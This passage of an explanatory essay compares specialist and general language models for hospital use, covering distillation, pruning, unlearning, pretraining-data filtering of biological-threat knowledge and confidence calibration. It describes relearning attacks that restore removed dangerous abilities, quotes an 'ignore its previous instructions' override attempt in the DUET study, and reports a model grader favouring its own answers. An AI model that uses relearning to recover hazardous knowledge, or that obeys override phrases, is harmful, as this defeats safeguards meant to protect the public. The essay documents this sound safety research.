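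Very small models can outperform larger ones when the task is simple enough. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters sorted patients' requests into a hospital's categories more accurately than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical one. The researchers call the comparison asymmetric because only the small model had trained on that hospital's data, but a hospital choosing a tool to sort messages might face this same choice. A specialist looks most competitive when it chooses from a fixed set of answers. Answering the father's question safely requires open-ended reasoning, even though it may look like that kind of task.

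### Stein's paradox

Stein's paradox, a statistical result about the best way to estimate several quantities at once, also gives a reason to expect that learning about many subjects together can reduce mistakes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this argument "very compelling", although they favour specialisation.

Suppose researchers run ten separate trials to measure how much ten unrelated drugs lower blood pressure, and each measurement has a typical error of 1 unit. The obvious estimate for each drug is the result of its own trial. Adding up the squared errors for all ten drugs then gives an expected total of 10. The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein found a formula with a lower expected total, whatever the true effects are:

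$$\hat{\theta}_i = \left(1-\frac{k-2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\right)x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the trial result for drug $i$, $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the improved estimate and $k$ is the number of drugs, which must be at least three. The formula shrinks every result towards zero by the same proportion, which depends on all ten trials. If the squared results add up to 40, each estimate shrinks by 8/40, or a fifth. A smaller sum suggests the results are mostly noise, so the formula shrinks them by a larger proportion. If none of the drugs works, the expected total error falls from 10 to 2. If the effects are large, the formula changes little and the benefit almost disappears.

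The formula reduces the total error across all the drugs, but it can increase the error for one of them. If nine of the drugs do nothing and the tenth lowers blood pressure by 6 units, the formula will on average estimate the tenth drug's effect at about 5, which is less accurate than the estimate from that drug's trial alone. A model that learns from many subjects could similarly make fewer mistakes overall but more in an unusual branch of medicine.

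El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that Stein's paradox may help explain why models improve so much when they train on varied data. They give the example of recommendation systems, which predict one person's preferences better by also using the choices of similar people. However, Stein's paradox is a theorem about simple estimates and doesn't prove that a broad language model will be more accurate.

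Their objection about the cost of computation matters less to a hospital using an existing general model, because another company has already paid for the training. The hospital still has to pay to run the model, and the cost difference between the smaller MedGemma and its most expensive rival shows how expensive that can be.

Their other objection was that some of the data may not be safe to learn from. Combining datasets can make it easier to identify the people in them, and it lets malicious data in one place affect results elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that pooling data in recommendation systems has given fake accounts enormous influence over what billions of people see. This is a good reason to train a specialist from scratch on carefully checked data, but a weaker reason to use the usual kind of specialist, which starts from a general model and may inherit the effects of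 any poisoned data in its pretraining.

### Maintaining one system or many

A hospital that uses ten specialist models has to test, update and secure each one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes an alternative in which developers adapt a broad model to many healthcare tasks, from searching patient records to answering patients' questions. It presents this as an opportunity and doesn't measure whether such a system would be safer or easier to maintain.

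A general model may be easier to update if it looks up current guidelines before it answers, a method known as retrieval. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a common drug, staff can replace one document, while specialists that learned the old limit in training may need retraining and retesting. But a specialist can use retrieval too, so this is an argument for keeping changeable facts outside the model, whether it is broad or narrow.

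Testing one general model also takes nearly as much work as testing several specialists. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one in every 1,000 questions about a subject, testers need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten specialists would need 30,000 questions in all. A general model that does the same ten jobs needs nearly as many, because good answers about children's doses reveal little about cancer drugs. Using one model reduces work mainly on the parts that every department shares, such as access controls, filters and records of past answers. A hospital can concentrate its security staff on one set of these.

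Specialist products may also get less scrutiny. Vishwanath and colleagues observe that clinical tools are often presented as safer than general models but are rarely tested independently. Popular general models attract more outside testers, although few will examine how a particular hospital uses the models.

The safeguards have had mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, but they don't believe it enables models to reason about uncertainty. Monitoring is harder because people can't check every answer, and operators may want another AI model to do it. Feng and colleagues had three general models grade the same pairs of answers as the doctors. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best but ranked the others differently. On a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, average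 agreement with the doctors was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which tended to favour its own answers. Combining the three graders gave −0.07. These figures are rough because only four systems were ranked, and choosing the better of two answers is a different task from spotting a dangerous one. Even so, a hospital should test a general model as a reviewer before using it to replace experts.

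Relying on one system also means a single failure can affect every department. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the 2023 attack on Microsoft's online email service, in which foreign hackers compromised several American institutions through infrastructure shared with many other customers. They recommend interchangeable modules from different developers, so that another can take over when one fails. Ten specialists provide this protection only if some can do each other's jobs and don't share the same weaknesses. If the hospital distilled all ten from one teacher, they may well make the same mistakes.

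## Whether distillation removes abilities outside the domain

A hospital that picks a specialist model because it can do less needs to know whether the model's other abilities are gone or just unused. That depends mostly on the student's weights before distillation. A student that starts with random weights and trains only on text about drug doses has no chance to learn to write computer viruses. But if the student starts as a general model that can already write them, training on doses is unlikely to remove that ability.

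*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changes the abilities a model learned in pretraining. It usually adds a "wrapper", a small change on top of the old abilities that makes them seem to have changed. A few steps of further training on a relevant task can bring a hidden ability back. This probably applies to DiagnosticSLM and MedGemma, which both started as general models.

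Starting from random weights doesn't guarantee a narrow model either, because text on one subject contains traces of others. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted it. Soft targets can also carry traces. Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise a 3 from training data that contained no 3s.

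Researchers test whether an ability has been removed by trying to bring it back. They fine-tune the model on the missing subject, which they call a relearning attack, and compare its progress with that of a model that never had the ability. If the tested model learns much faster, its weights have probably kept part of the ability.

### Learning a narrow skill from scratch

The surest way to avoid leftover abilities would be to train a narrow model from random weights. Michaud and colleagues studied when this is possible, using an artificial puzzle in which they controlled how skills depended on each other. Each input is a string of 68 zeros and ones. The first four digits are switches, and each switch has its own four positions among the other 64. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches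 are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together.

The combined puzzle is hard because a partial solution doesn't improve accuracy. Changing any one of the 16 digits changes the answer, so a network that tracks only 15 of them does no better than chance. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 489 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple puzzles and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 learned the combined puzzle, usually in the first 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. A network with broader training probably works out the answer for each group of four first, then combines the four answers, so it never has to find all 16 positions at once. Networks with one internal layer instead of two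 had less room to work in stages, but 19 of 40 still learned the combined puzzle from the mixture.

Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. The extra training that helped was also closely related to the goal, since the simple puzzles were parts of the combined one. By analogy, a drug-dosing model might need to practise reading and arithmetic, but the experiment gives no reason to train it on unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

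### Why pruning leaves unwanted skills behind

If a narrow skill needs broad training, developers could train a general network and then prune the parts they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, or processing units. To test whether each skill does, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of puzzles, then tried to remove one family's combined puzzle while keeping the other's.

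They gave each neuron a score based on how much the network's error on the wanted puzzle changed without it:

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^{*})\big]\right|$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the loss of the full network, $L(\theta_g^{*})$ is its loss after neuron $g$ is removed, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples of the wanted puzzle. The researchers deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first, then trained the network on the wanted puzzle for 1,000 steps to repair it. That is too little training to learn a combined puzzle from scratch, so if the skill came back, the network must have kept part of the mechanism for it.

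The researchers pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted puzzle. Even then, a little training on the other puzzle often brought back some of the unwanted skill. Some neurons had high scores for puzzles in both families, which means the skills were entangled. Pruning by this score keeps such neurons because the score measures only their usefulness for the wanted puzzle.

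The amount of entanglement varied with the network's random starting weights. In some networks, the most aggressive pruning did remove the unwanted skill. A developer who prunes a real model would have to try to restore the unwanted skills to find out whether pruning had removed them.

### What the group-lasso penalty changed

Michaud and colleagues then tried to separate the skills before pruning. They trained the network further on the wanted puzzle alone, and added a penalty called the group lasso to the loss:

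$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights into and out of one neuron, along with its bias, a constant added to its input. A neuron with just two weights, 3 and 4, would add 5 to the sum. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is 0.001 here. The penalty pushes each group towards zero with the same force however small its weights become, so neurons that don't help with the wanted puzzle tend to have all their weights reduced to zero. Useful neurons remain because losing them would increase the first term by more than it reduced the second.

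After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network much further without losing the wanted skill. They could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning, at least with brief retraining.

The penalty worked less well on a language model. It made Llama-3.2-1B easier to prune but slightly worse at predicting Python code, and pruning the model without the penalty and then repairing it seemed more efficient. Michaud and colleagues therefore left out the penalty when they compared methods on Python. In the puzzle networks, pruning without the penalty had often left unwanted skills behind.

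### Pruning against distillation

In the first comparison, the narrow task was to recognise only the even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and scored 98.7% on the test images. Michaud and colleagues compared pruning this network with distilling it into new, smaller ones at a temperature of 20, and with training small networks without a teacher. Pruning reached the target of 97% accuracy with fewer training examples than the other two methods. It also produced smaller networks, since the others couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

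The second comparison used Python files from GitHub. The researchers deleted 50% to 95% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 50% to 90% of the channels that carry information between its layers, then trained what was left on Python. They also trained new networks on the soft targets of Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 2, and others on the Python files alone. For a given size and amount of Python text, the pruned models had substantially lower loss than the new networks.

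This comparison favours pruning, because the pruned models had already been trained, while the distilled students began with random weights. Llama-3.2-1B had been through Meta's pretraining, which the comparison leaves out when counting training text, and the pruned digit networks started as the trained teacher. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining a student before distillation substantially improved the results. They also list Llama 3.2 among the models whose developers combined pruning with distillation, so even the pruned Llama model probably owed some of its ability to distillation.

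They conclude that pruning is more efficient for someone who already has a general model. Starting from that model is a problem for safety, though, because the pretrained weights that made it quick to restore the Python skill also contained whatever else Llama had learned.

Another result suggests that much of this knowledge could survive. After enough further training, deleting neurons and channels at random worked about as well as deleting those estimated to matter least for Python. In one case, when a carefully pruned model had recovered the original's loss of about 1.30 on Python text, a randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. Llama's Python knowledge doesn't seem to be stored in a separate set of neurons that this kind of pruning can find. Its knowledge of other subjects may be just as widely spread, including through the neurons that remain after pruning.

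The most important limitation of both comparisons is that the researchers didn't check whether knowledge outside the domain survived. They could have tested the even-digit networks on odd digits, or asked the Python models to continue a passage about medicine.

### The same outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested directly whether an ability can be lost in distillation. They first showed why a model's outputs don't reliably show what its weights contain. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and chose Korean as the ability to remove. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone.

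They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero. They trained a student that started from random weights in the same way. All three models then produced almost the same outputs, and none of them was good at Korean.

The researchers then trained each model on about eight million tokens of Korean over 500 steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, and judged each model at the rate that restored the most Korean. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the student that had started with random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. A second experiment, with 300-million-parameter models, gave the same result when the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to remove were multiplication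 and division.

An evaluator who only asked questions couldn't have told the two students apart. Similarly, if a specialist failed every question about weapons, that would be good evidence that users can't easily get the information by asking, but weak evidence about what someone could recover from downloaded weights.

### Distilling after unlearning

Developers don't normally have an oracle, because making one means training a new model without the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had been through unlearning, and tried three unlearning methods. The first raises the model's error on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. The second, MaxEnt, pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability on unwanted text. The third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on that text in a random direction.

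All three methods suppressed the unwanted ability, but retraining soon restored it. The researchers then used each unlearned model as the teacher for a randomly initialized student of the same size. They trained the student with forward KL on the original mixture of text, without labelling which parts were unwanted. The student's training text therefore still included Korean, but the student could learn little Korean from the teacher's predictions.

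These students relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The protection was weaker when unlearning had worked badly. In the arithmetic test, the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. The RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student relearned the unwanted problems faster than the MaxEnt student did.

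The usual way of building a specialist includes neither part of this procedure. Hitachi's teachers hadn't unlearned anything, and its student, Llama-3.2-3B, already had general pretraining. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, distillation removed abilities because the student had to relearn everything from a teacher that no longer displayed them.

### A partly randomised student

Training a new student costs far more than fine-tuning an old one, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it. They call this method UNDO, and it sets the student's starting weights as follows:

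$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model remains. The student is a copy of the unlearned model when $\alpha = 0$ and starts from scratch when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. It then trained until it had recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or had completed one pass through the pretraining data.

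More damage gave better protection but took more computation to repair. For Korean, protection increased roughly in line with the computation, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. The arithmetic models needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This comparison assumes the developer already has the original model.

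The method was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about two billion parameters. The researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests knowledge of dangerous subjects without including the most hazardous details. UNDO made the unlearned models more resistant to retraining on both biology and cybersecurity, even when the researchers varied the attack. But other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

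UNDO also made Gemma worse at other tasks. With $\alpha = 0.25$, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 49% after repair, down from 55%. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value that worked well in the smaller experiments, it was 25%, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since they used 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's pretraining. They expect AI companies to do better with more computing power and the original data, but they haven't tested this.

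Other researchers are trying to make unlearning last without training a fresh student. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a method that targets minor components of a model's internal activity. Adding it to existing methods reduced, but didn't eliminate, the knowledge that retraining restored on WMDP. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) examines whether unlearning lasts longer if it moves the weights further from their original values. Distance was an unreliable predictor, partly because random damage also moves the weights. It was more informative to check whether unlearning changed the weights that the unwanted ability needs and spared the others.

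Distillation can also transfer a refusal without removing any knowledge. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is a model with a prompt that makes it refuse certain questions, and the student learns to refuse without the prompt. In a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter, telling the student to ignore its previous instructions had little effect. That resistance protects against users who can only write prompts, but it doesn't show that the student has lost its knowledge of the books.

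### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can avoid the need for unlearning by removing unwanted text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Software searched each document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". The stricter version removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main pretraining collection and 9% of a smaller final-stage collection. In the other version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it labeled harmless, which reduced the share removed to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation for training.

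The researchers adapted the biology part of WMDP because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also ran a second test that didn't show models the options. In the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not appear to decline.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly broke those safeguards, while the filtered models still lacked that knowledge after the same fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

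| | Lee and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Unlearn, then distil into a fresh or partly randomised student | Filter the text, then pretrain from scratch |
| Largest model with random starting weights | 300 million parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Text to label or check | About 0.01% of the pretraining data | All of it |
| Computation | 60–80% of retraining on filtered data, for the strongest form of UNDO | Full pretraining, plus less than 1% for the classifier |
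| Longest retraining attack on those models | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens for Korean | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens |

The evidence for filtering is stronger because the tests used a much larger model and a much longer attack. Distillation after unlearning is more practical for a developer who already has a general model and can't check all of its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier in itself. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think suitable text would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Text on everyday medicine or car repair would be much easier to get, because plenty of good material is freely available.

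Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used the passage about as well as the unfiltered model did. A specialist that looks things up on the web could therefore help with a subject it never learned. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful text, mostly prevented filtered models from using such passages. None of the models withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.

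The results apply to factual knowledge, and filtering seems less effective against general tendencies such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts from a small set of documents to answer questions about viruses, but can be abusive without special knowledge. A student can also pick up unwanted tendencies from its teacher, which raises separate problems.

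### Keeping knowledge in removable parameters

At this scale, a filter will mislabel some text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make these errors less harmful by reserving part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the software switches those parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Uncertain text can change both parts. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

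This training method addresses the entanglement that made pruning unreliable in Michaud and colleagues' networks, because it determines which parameters learn the skill. It also worked on some unlabelled text. In a test with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish.

The researchers then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the ability took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. It took 85 million when only biology articles were filtered out of the training data, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and earth science were filtered out as well. Reserving parameters therefore resisted relearning as well as the stricter filter did, while preserving more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. It also made learning everything else about 6% less efficient.

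### A general model without medicine

Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables indoors mentions salmonella once, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can hide the medical words and leave the rest. They chose medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it without damaging the models' knowledge of biology. The models they trained had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

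After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but did about as well as unfiltered models on subjects outside biology and medicine. An RMU model of the same size recovered with 1/13 as much medical text as the model whose medical tokens the researchers had hidden. With every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover, but the advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size.

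A hospital wouldn't want this model, but it shows that a model can lack a chosen ability without being a specialist. O'Brien and colleagues' models also kept their general knowledge. If Hitachi had fine-tuned one of those models on car repair, the filtering would have left the result without knowledge of biological threats, whether or not it also lost its knowledge of cooking or history. Developers can therefore make an inability argument for a generalist too, if they can identify the dangerous subjects in advance. A narrow model would also lack dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to list, but none of these experiments produced such a model and confirmed that its other abilities were gone.

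Rathi and Radford's filtered models still answered common health questions despite the missing knowledge. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, which a patient would probably notice. Others were fluent but false, including one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips.

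## Whether a distilled model knows when it may be wrong

The false answer about dry lips would have been less dangerous if it had come with a low confidence score. A patient who saw "10% confident" next to a list of serious diseases would probably have looked for a second opinion. Such warnings are useful only if the small model is calibrated.

Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages all language models to guess. Distillation can make this worse. A student model may copy its teacher's confident manner without the knowledge behind it, learn to state facts it has no knowledge of, or pick up overconfidence the teacher already had.

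### Sounding like the teacher

After Stanford released Alpaca in March 2023, other developers fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much such models learn by training models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Paid raters who compared answers judged the imitators competitive with ChatGPT.

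In automatic tests, however, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between the original small model and ChatGPT on tasks that the training data barely covered. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the human raters often missed the difference.

This is a particular risk for specialist models, because their training data covers one subject well and others hardly at all. A car-repair model trained on thousands of confident answers about brakes may answer a question about battery acid just as confidently. The 2023 study didn't measure stated confidence, though, so it shows only that people can mistake a student model's fluency for knowledge.

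### Learning to state unfamiliar facts

Suppose a teacher model generates a training answer that gives the correct torque for a wheel nut on a rare car. A three-billion-parameter student model that has never been trained on this figure can't derive it from anything else it has learned. Training still rewards the student for producing the number, so it may start giving precise figures whether or not it has learned the correct ones.

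Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then varied the share of unfamiliar facts in its fine-tuning data. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions falsely, and the increase was proportional to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned. Stopping training early prevented much of this increase.

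The experiment didn't involve a teacher, so applying its result to distillation is an inference. But developers usually choose a teacher because it knows more than the student, so the teacher's answers are likely to contain many facts the student lacks. Developers could question the student before training and leave out facts it shows no sign of knowing, but this would also remove some of the knowledge they wanted to transfer. On-policy distillation may reduce this risk, because it trains the student on text the student could already write.

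### Copying an overconfident teacher

Brown and Russell, who trained small students using a probe of the teacher's internal activity, also measured confidence. They defined a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, averaged over the test's algebra questions.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
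| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | about 21 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | about 2 |
| Student trained on the probe's probabilities | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The ordinary student was less overconfident than its teacher but still far too confident. Its accuracy was only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so a user who saw a confidence of 48% would greatly overestimate its chance of being right.

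The probe mainly improved calibration. A student trained on the correct answers alone scored 29.3%, compared with 29.4% for the probe-trained student.

This is useful evidence about distilling a large model into a small one, since the teacher had about 80 times as many parameters as the student. But it comes from a single set of multiple-choice questions within the students' domain. The small gap is also an average, so the probe-trained student's confidence may still have been wrong on individual questions.

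### Full probabilities and top choices

A student can copy a larger model without becoming overconfident. Suppose that after "Take the tablets with", a teacher gives 60% to "food" and 30% to "water", and that people use the words this often. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities learns to give "food" 60%, which is calibrated. A student trained only on the teacher's top choice always has "food" as its target, so it learns to give "food" nearly 100%, though it will be right only 60% of the time.

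Busbridge and colleagues found this pattern in students with 198 million parameters. The students trained on full probabilities were well calibrated against real text, with small deviations at very low and very high confidence. The students trained on top choices were overconfident.

When the researchers increased the training text from about four billion tokens to 128 billion, calibration improved for the students trained on full probabilities but worsened for those trained on top choices, because more data can't correct the bias in top choices as a training target. Even the students trained on full probabilities didn't reproduce their teachers perfectly, and they had the most trouble where the teacher was most confident.

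Developers who have only the teacher's written answers to train on may create the same bias if they keep just the highest-scoring answer to each question instead of sampling at random.

The full-probability method worked partly because the teachers were well calibrated. They had only been pretrained, whereas Brown and Russell's overconfident teacher had also been trained to follow instructions. Busbridge and colleagues measured confidence only in the next token of ordinary web text, the kind of text their students had trained on, so the results don't cover out-of-domain questions.

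### A teacher that has seen the solution

A teacher can also be confident for a good reason that the student doesn't share. This happens in the self-distillation methods Zhang and colleagues studied, where only the teacher copy of the model sees a correct solution. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for both the reasoning and the confidence stated at the end of each answer.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also sees the solution $z$. A calibrated student should report $\mu(x)$. If seeing the solution never lowers the expected success rate and sometimes raises it, then on average:

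$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)\big] > 0$$

Suppose a student model calculates a child's syrup dose correctly in six out of ten attempts. A teacher model that has read the solution might be right 99% of the time and report 99% confidence. That confidence is reasonable for the teacher, but a student that learns to repeat it will be overconfident by 39 percentage points.

Developers deliberately give the teacher correct solutions or successful attempts as extra information. If they mixed helpful and misleading hints instead, the differences might cancel out. Seeing a solution also narrows the range of answers the teacher is likely to give, and training on reverse KL pushes the student to concentrate its probability in the same way.

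The inequality shows that the training target is too high, which follows almost directly from assuming that the solution helps. It doesn't show how closely a student will follow that target, or whether accuracy will rise enough to make up for it.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) shows the teacher copy a prepared demonstration, while self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) shows it one of the model's own successful attempts. For Qwen3-8B on the science questions, which were about chemistry, the results were:

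| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 |
| After SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 |
| After SDPO | 93.5% | 80.6% | 12.9 |

Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and expands the overconfidence gap, but their figures don't support it. They tested both methods on two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and on two tasks, answering science questions and using software tools. In all eight combinations, mean confidence rose but accuracy rose more, so the gap narrowed.

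Some of the improvements were tiny. On tool use, for example, Qwen3-8B's gap fell from 32.4 points to 32.0 with SDFT and 31.1 with SDPO. It is fairer to say that distillation usually left the models severely overconfident than that it made them more so.

The evidence of harm is better for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones and scored each model by how often the right answer had the higher confidence, counting ties as failures. On tool use, SDFT reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 39.6% to 8.5%, because the model reported almost complete confidence in nearly every answer. An operator could hardly have used that confidence to choose which answers staff should review. But the score fell in only two of the eight combinations and rose in the other six.

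The teacher and student were the same model, so these experiments test the effect of giving the teacher extra information. They don't show what happens when a small model learns from a large one. A large teacher would also have extra information if it could consult a hospital's records while writing answers that the student later had to produce from memory.

Zhang and colleagues repeated SDFT on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Mean confidence stayed close to 100% at every size, although the smallest model was wrong nearly half the time.

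### Training the student on its own success rate

Zhang and colleagues' fix, called calibration-aware on-policy distillation, replaces the teacher's confidence with a measurement of the student's ability. During training, the student attempts each question eight times without seeing the solution, and software checks the answers. If five are right, the student's success rate is 62.5%. The software then replaces the stated confidence with this figure, both in the student's answer and in the example shown to the teacher, and distillation continues as before.

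The student still learns its reasoning from a teacher that has seen the solution. The confidence comes at the end of the answer, so changing it barely affects how the student learns the earlier steps. The software repeats the measurement during training because the student's success rate should improve.

With a single attempt, the target could only be 0% or 100%, so the student couldn't learn anything in between. In tests, models trained with four or fewer attempts stayed overconfident, and using more than eight brought little further benefit.

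This table shows the overconfidence gap in percentage points. Negative figures mean that the model was underconfident.

| Model and task | SDFT | Repaired SDFT | SDPO | Repaired SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 48.1 | −11.8 | 12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.0 | −0.7 | 31.1 | −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 43.0 | 8.1 | 31.9 | 22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 30.5 | 17.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 |

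The repair never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points and sometimes raised it by several. Reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence produced less accurate models. On the science questions, two such methods left Qwen3-8B with expected calibration errors of 0.143 and 0.151, close to the repaired SDPO model's 0.141, but with accuracies of only 65.8% and 61.6%, compared with 80.3% for the repaired model.

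The gap on tool use was only −0.7 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and the expected calibration error was still 0.228. Even so, the model's confidence had become much more informative, as right answers ranked above wrong ones in 55.5% of pairs, up from 8.5%.

In one example, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24. The ordinary and repaired models both wrongly added settings for language and Bible version that the user hadn't requested. The ordinary model reported 100% confidence and the repaired one 10%, so software could have held back the repaired model's request until a person checked it.

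The repair can also make a model too cautious. The smallest repaired Qwen3 model was about 58% accurate, but its mean reported confidence was roughly 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, using such models to answer easy questions and pass the rest to a larger model. This one would probably send many questions to the larger model that it could have answered correctly, which is safer than being overconfident but more expensive.

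The method also needs a way to check answers. Where there is no automatic check, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how often the student agrees with an answer from the teacher copy that has seen the solution. With SDFT, this substitute raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on science and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use. A hospital would still need reliable solutions to show the teacher, and judging whether two pieces of medical advice agree would be harder than comparing two multiple-choice answers.

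### Confidence on an unfamiliar task

All the confidence figures so far come from the same kind of material the students trained on. Zhang and colleagues also trained models with SDFT on one task and tested them on the other. For a specialist in software tools, a chemistry question is out of domain, even though general pretraining may allow the model to answer it. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence gives the following gaps, in percentage points:

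| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before distillation | After SDFT | After repaired SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | Science | 58.7 | 59.4 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | Tool use | 32.4 | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Tool use | Science | 49.3 | 57.4 | 37.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Science | Tool use | 36.7 | 37.2 | 32.0 |

On these unfamiliar tasks, ordinary distillation widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in all four tests, though three of the increases were too small to mean much. The exception was Olmo-3-7B, which became clearly more overconfident on science after training on tool use. Its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9% while its confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3%. The evidence that distillation worsens overconfidence is therefore slightly stronger outside the training domain than inside it.

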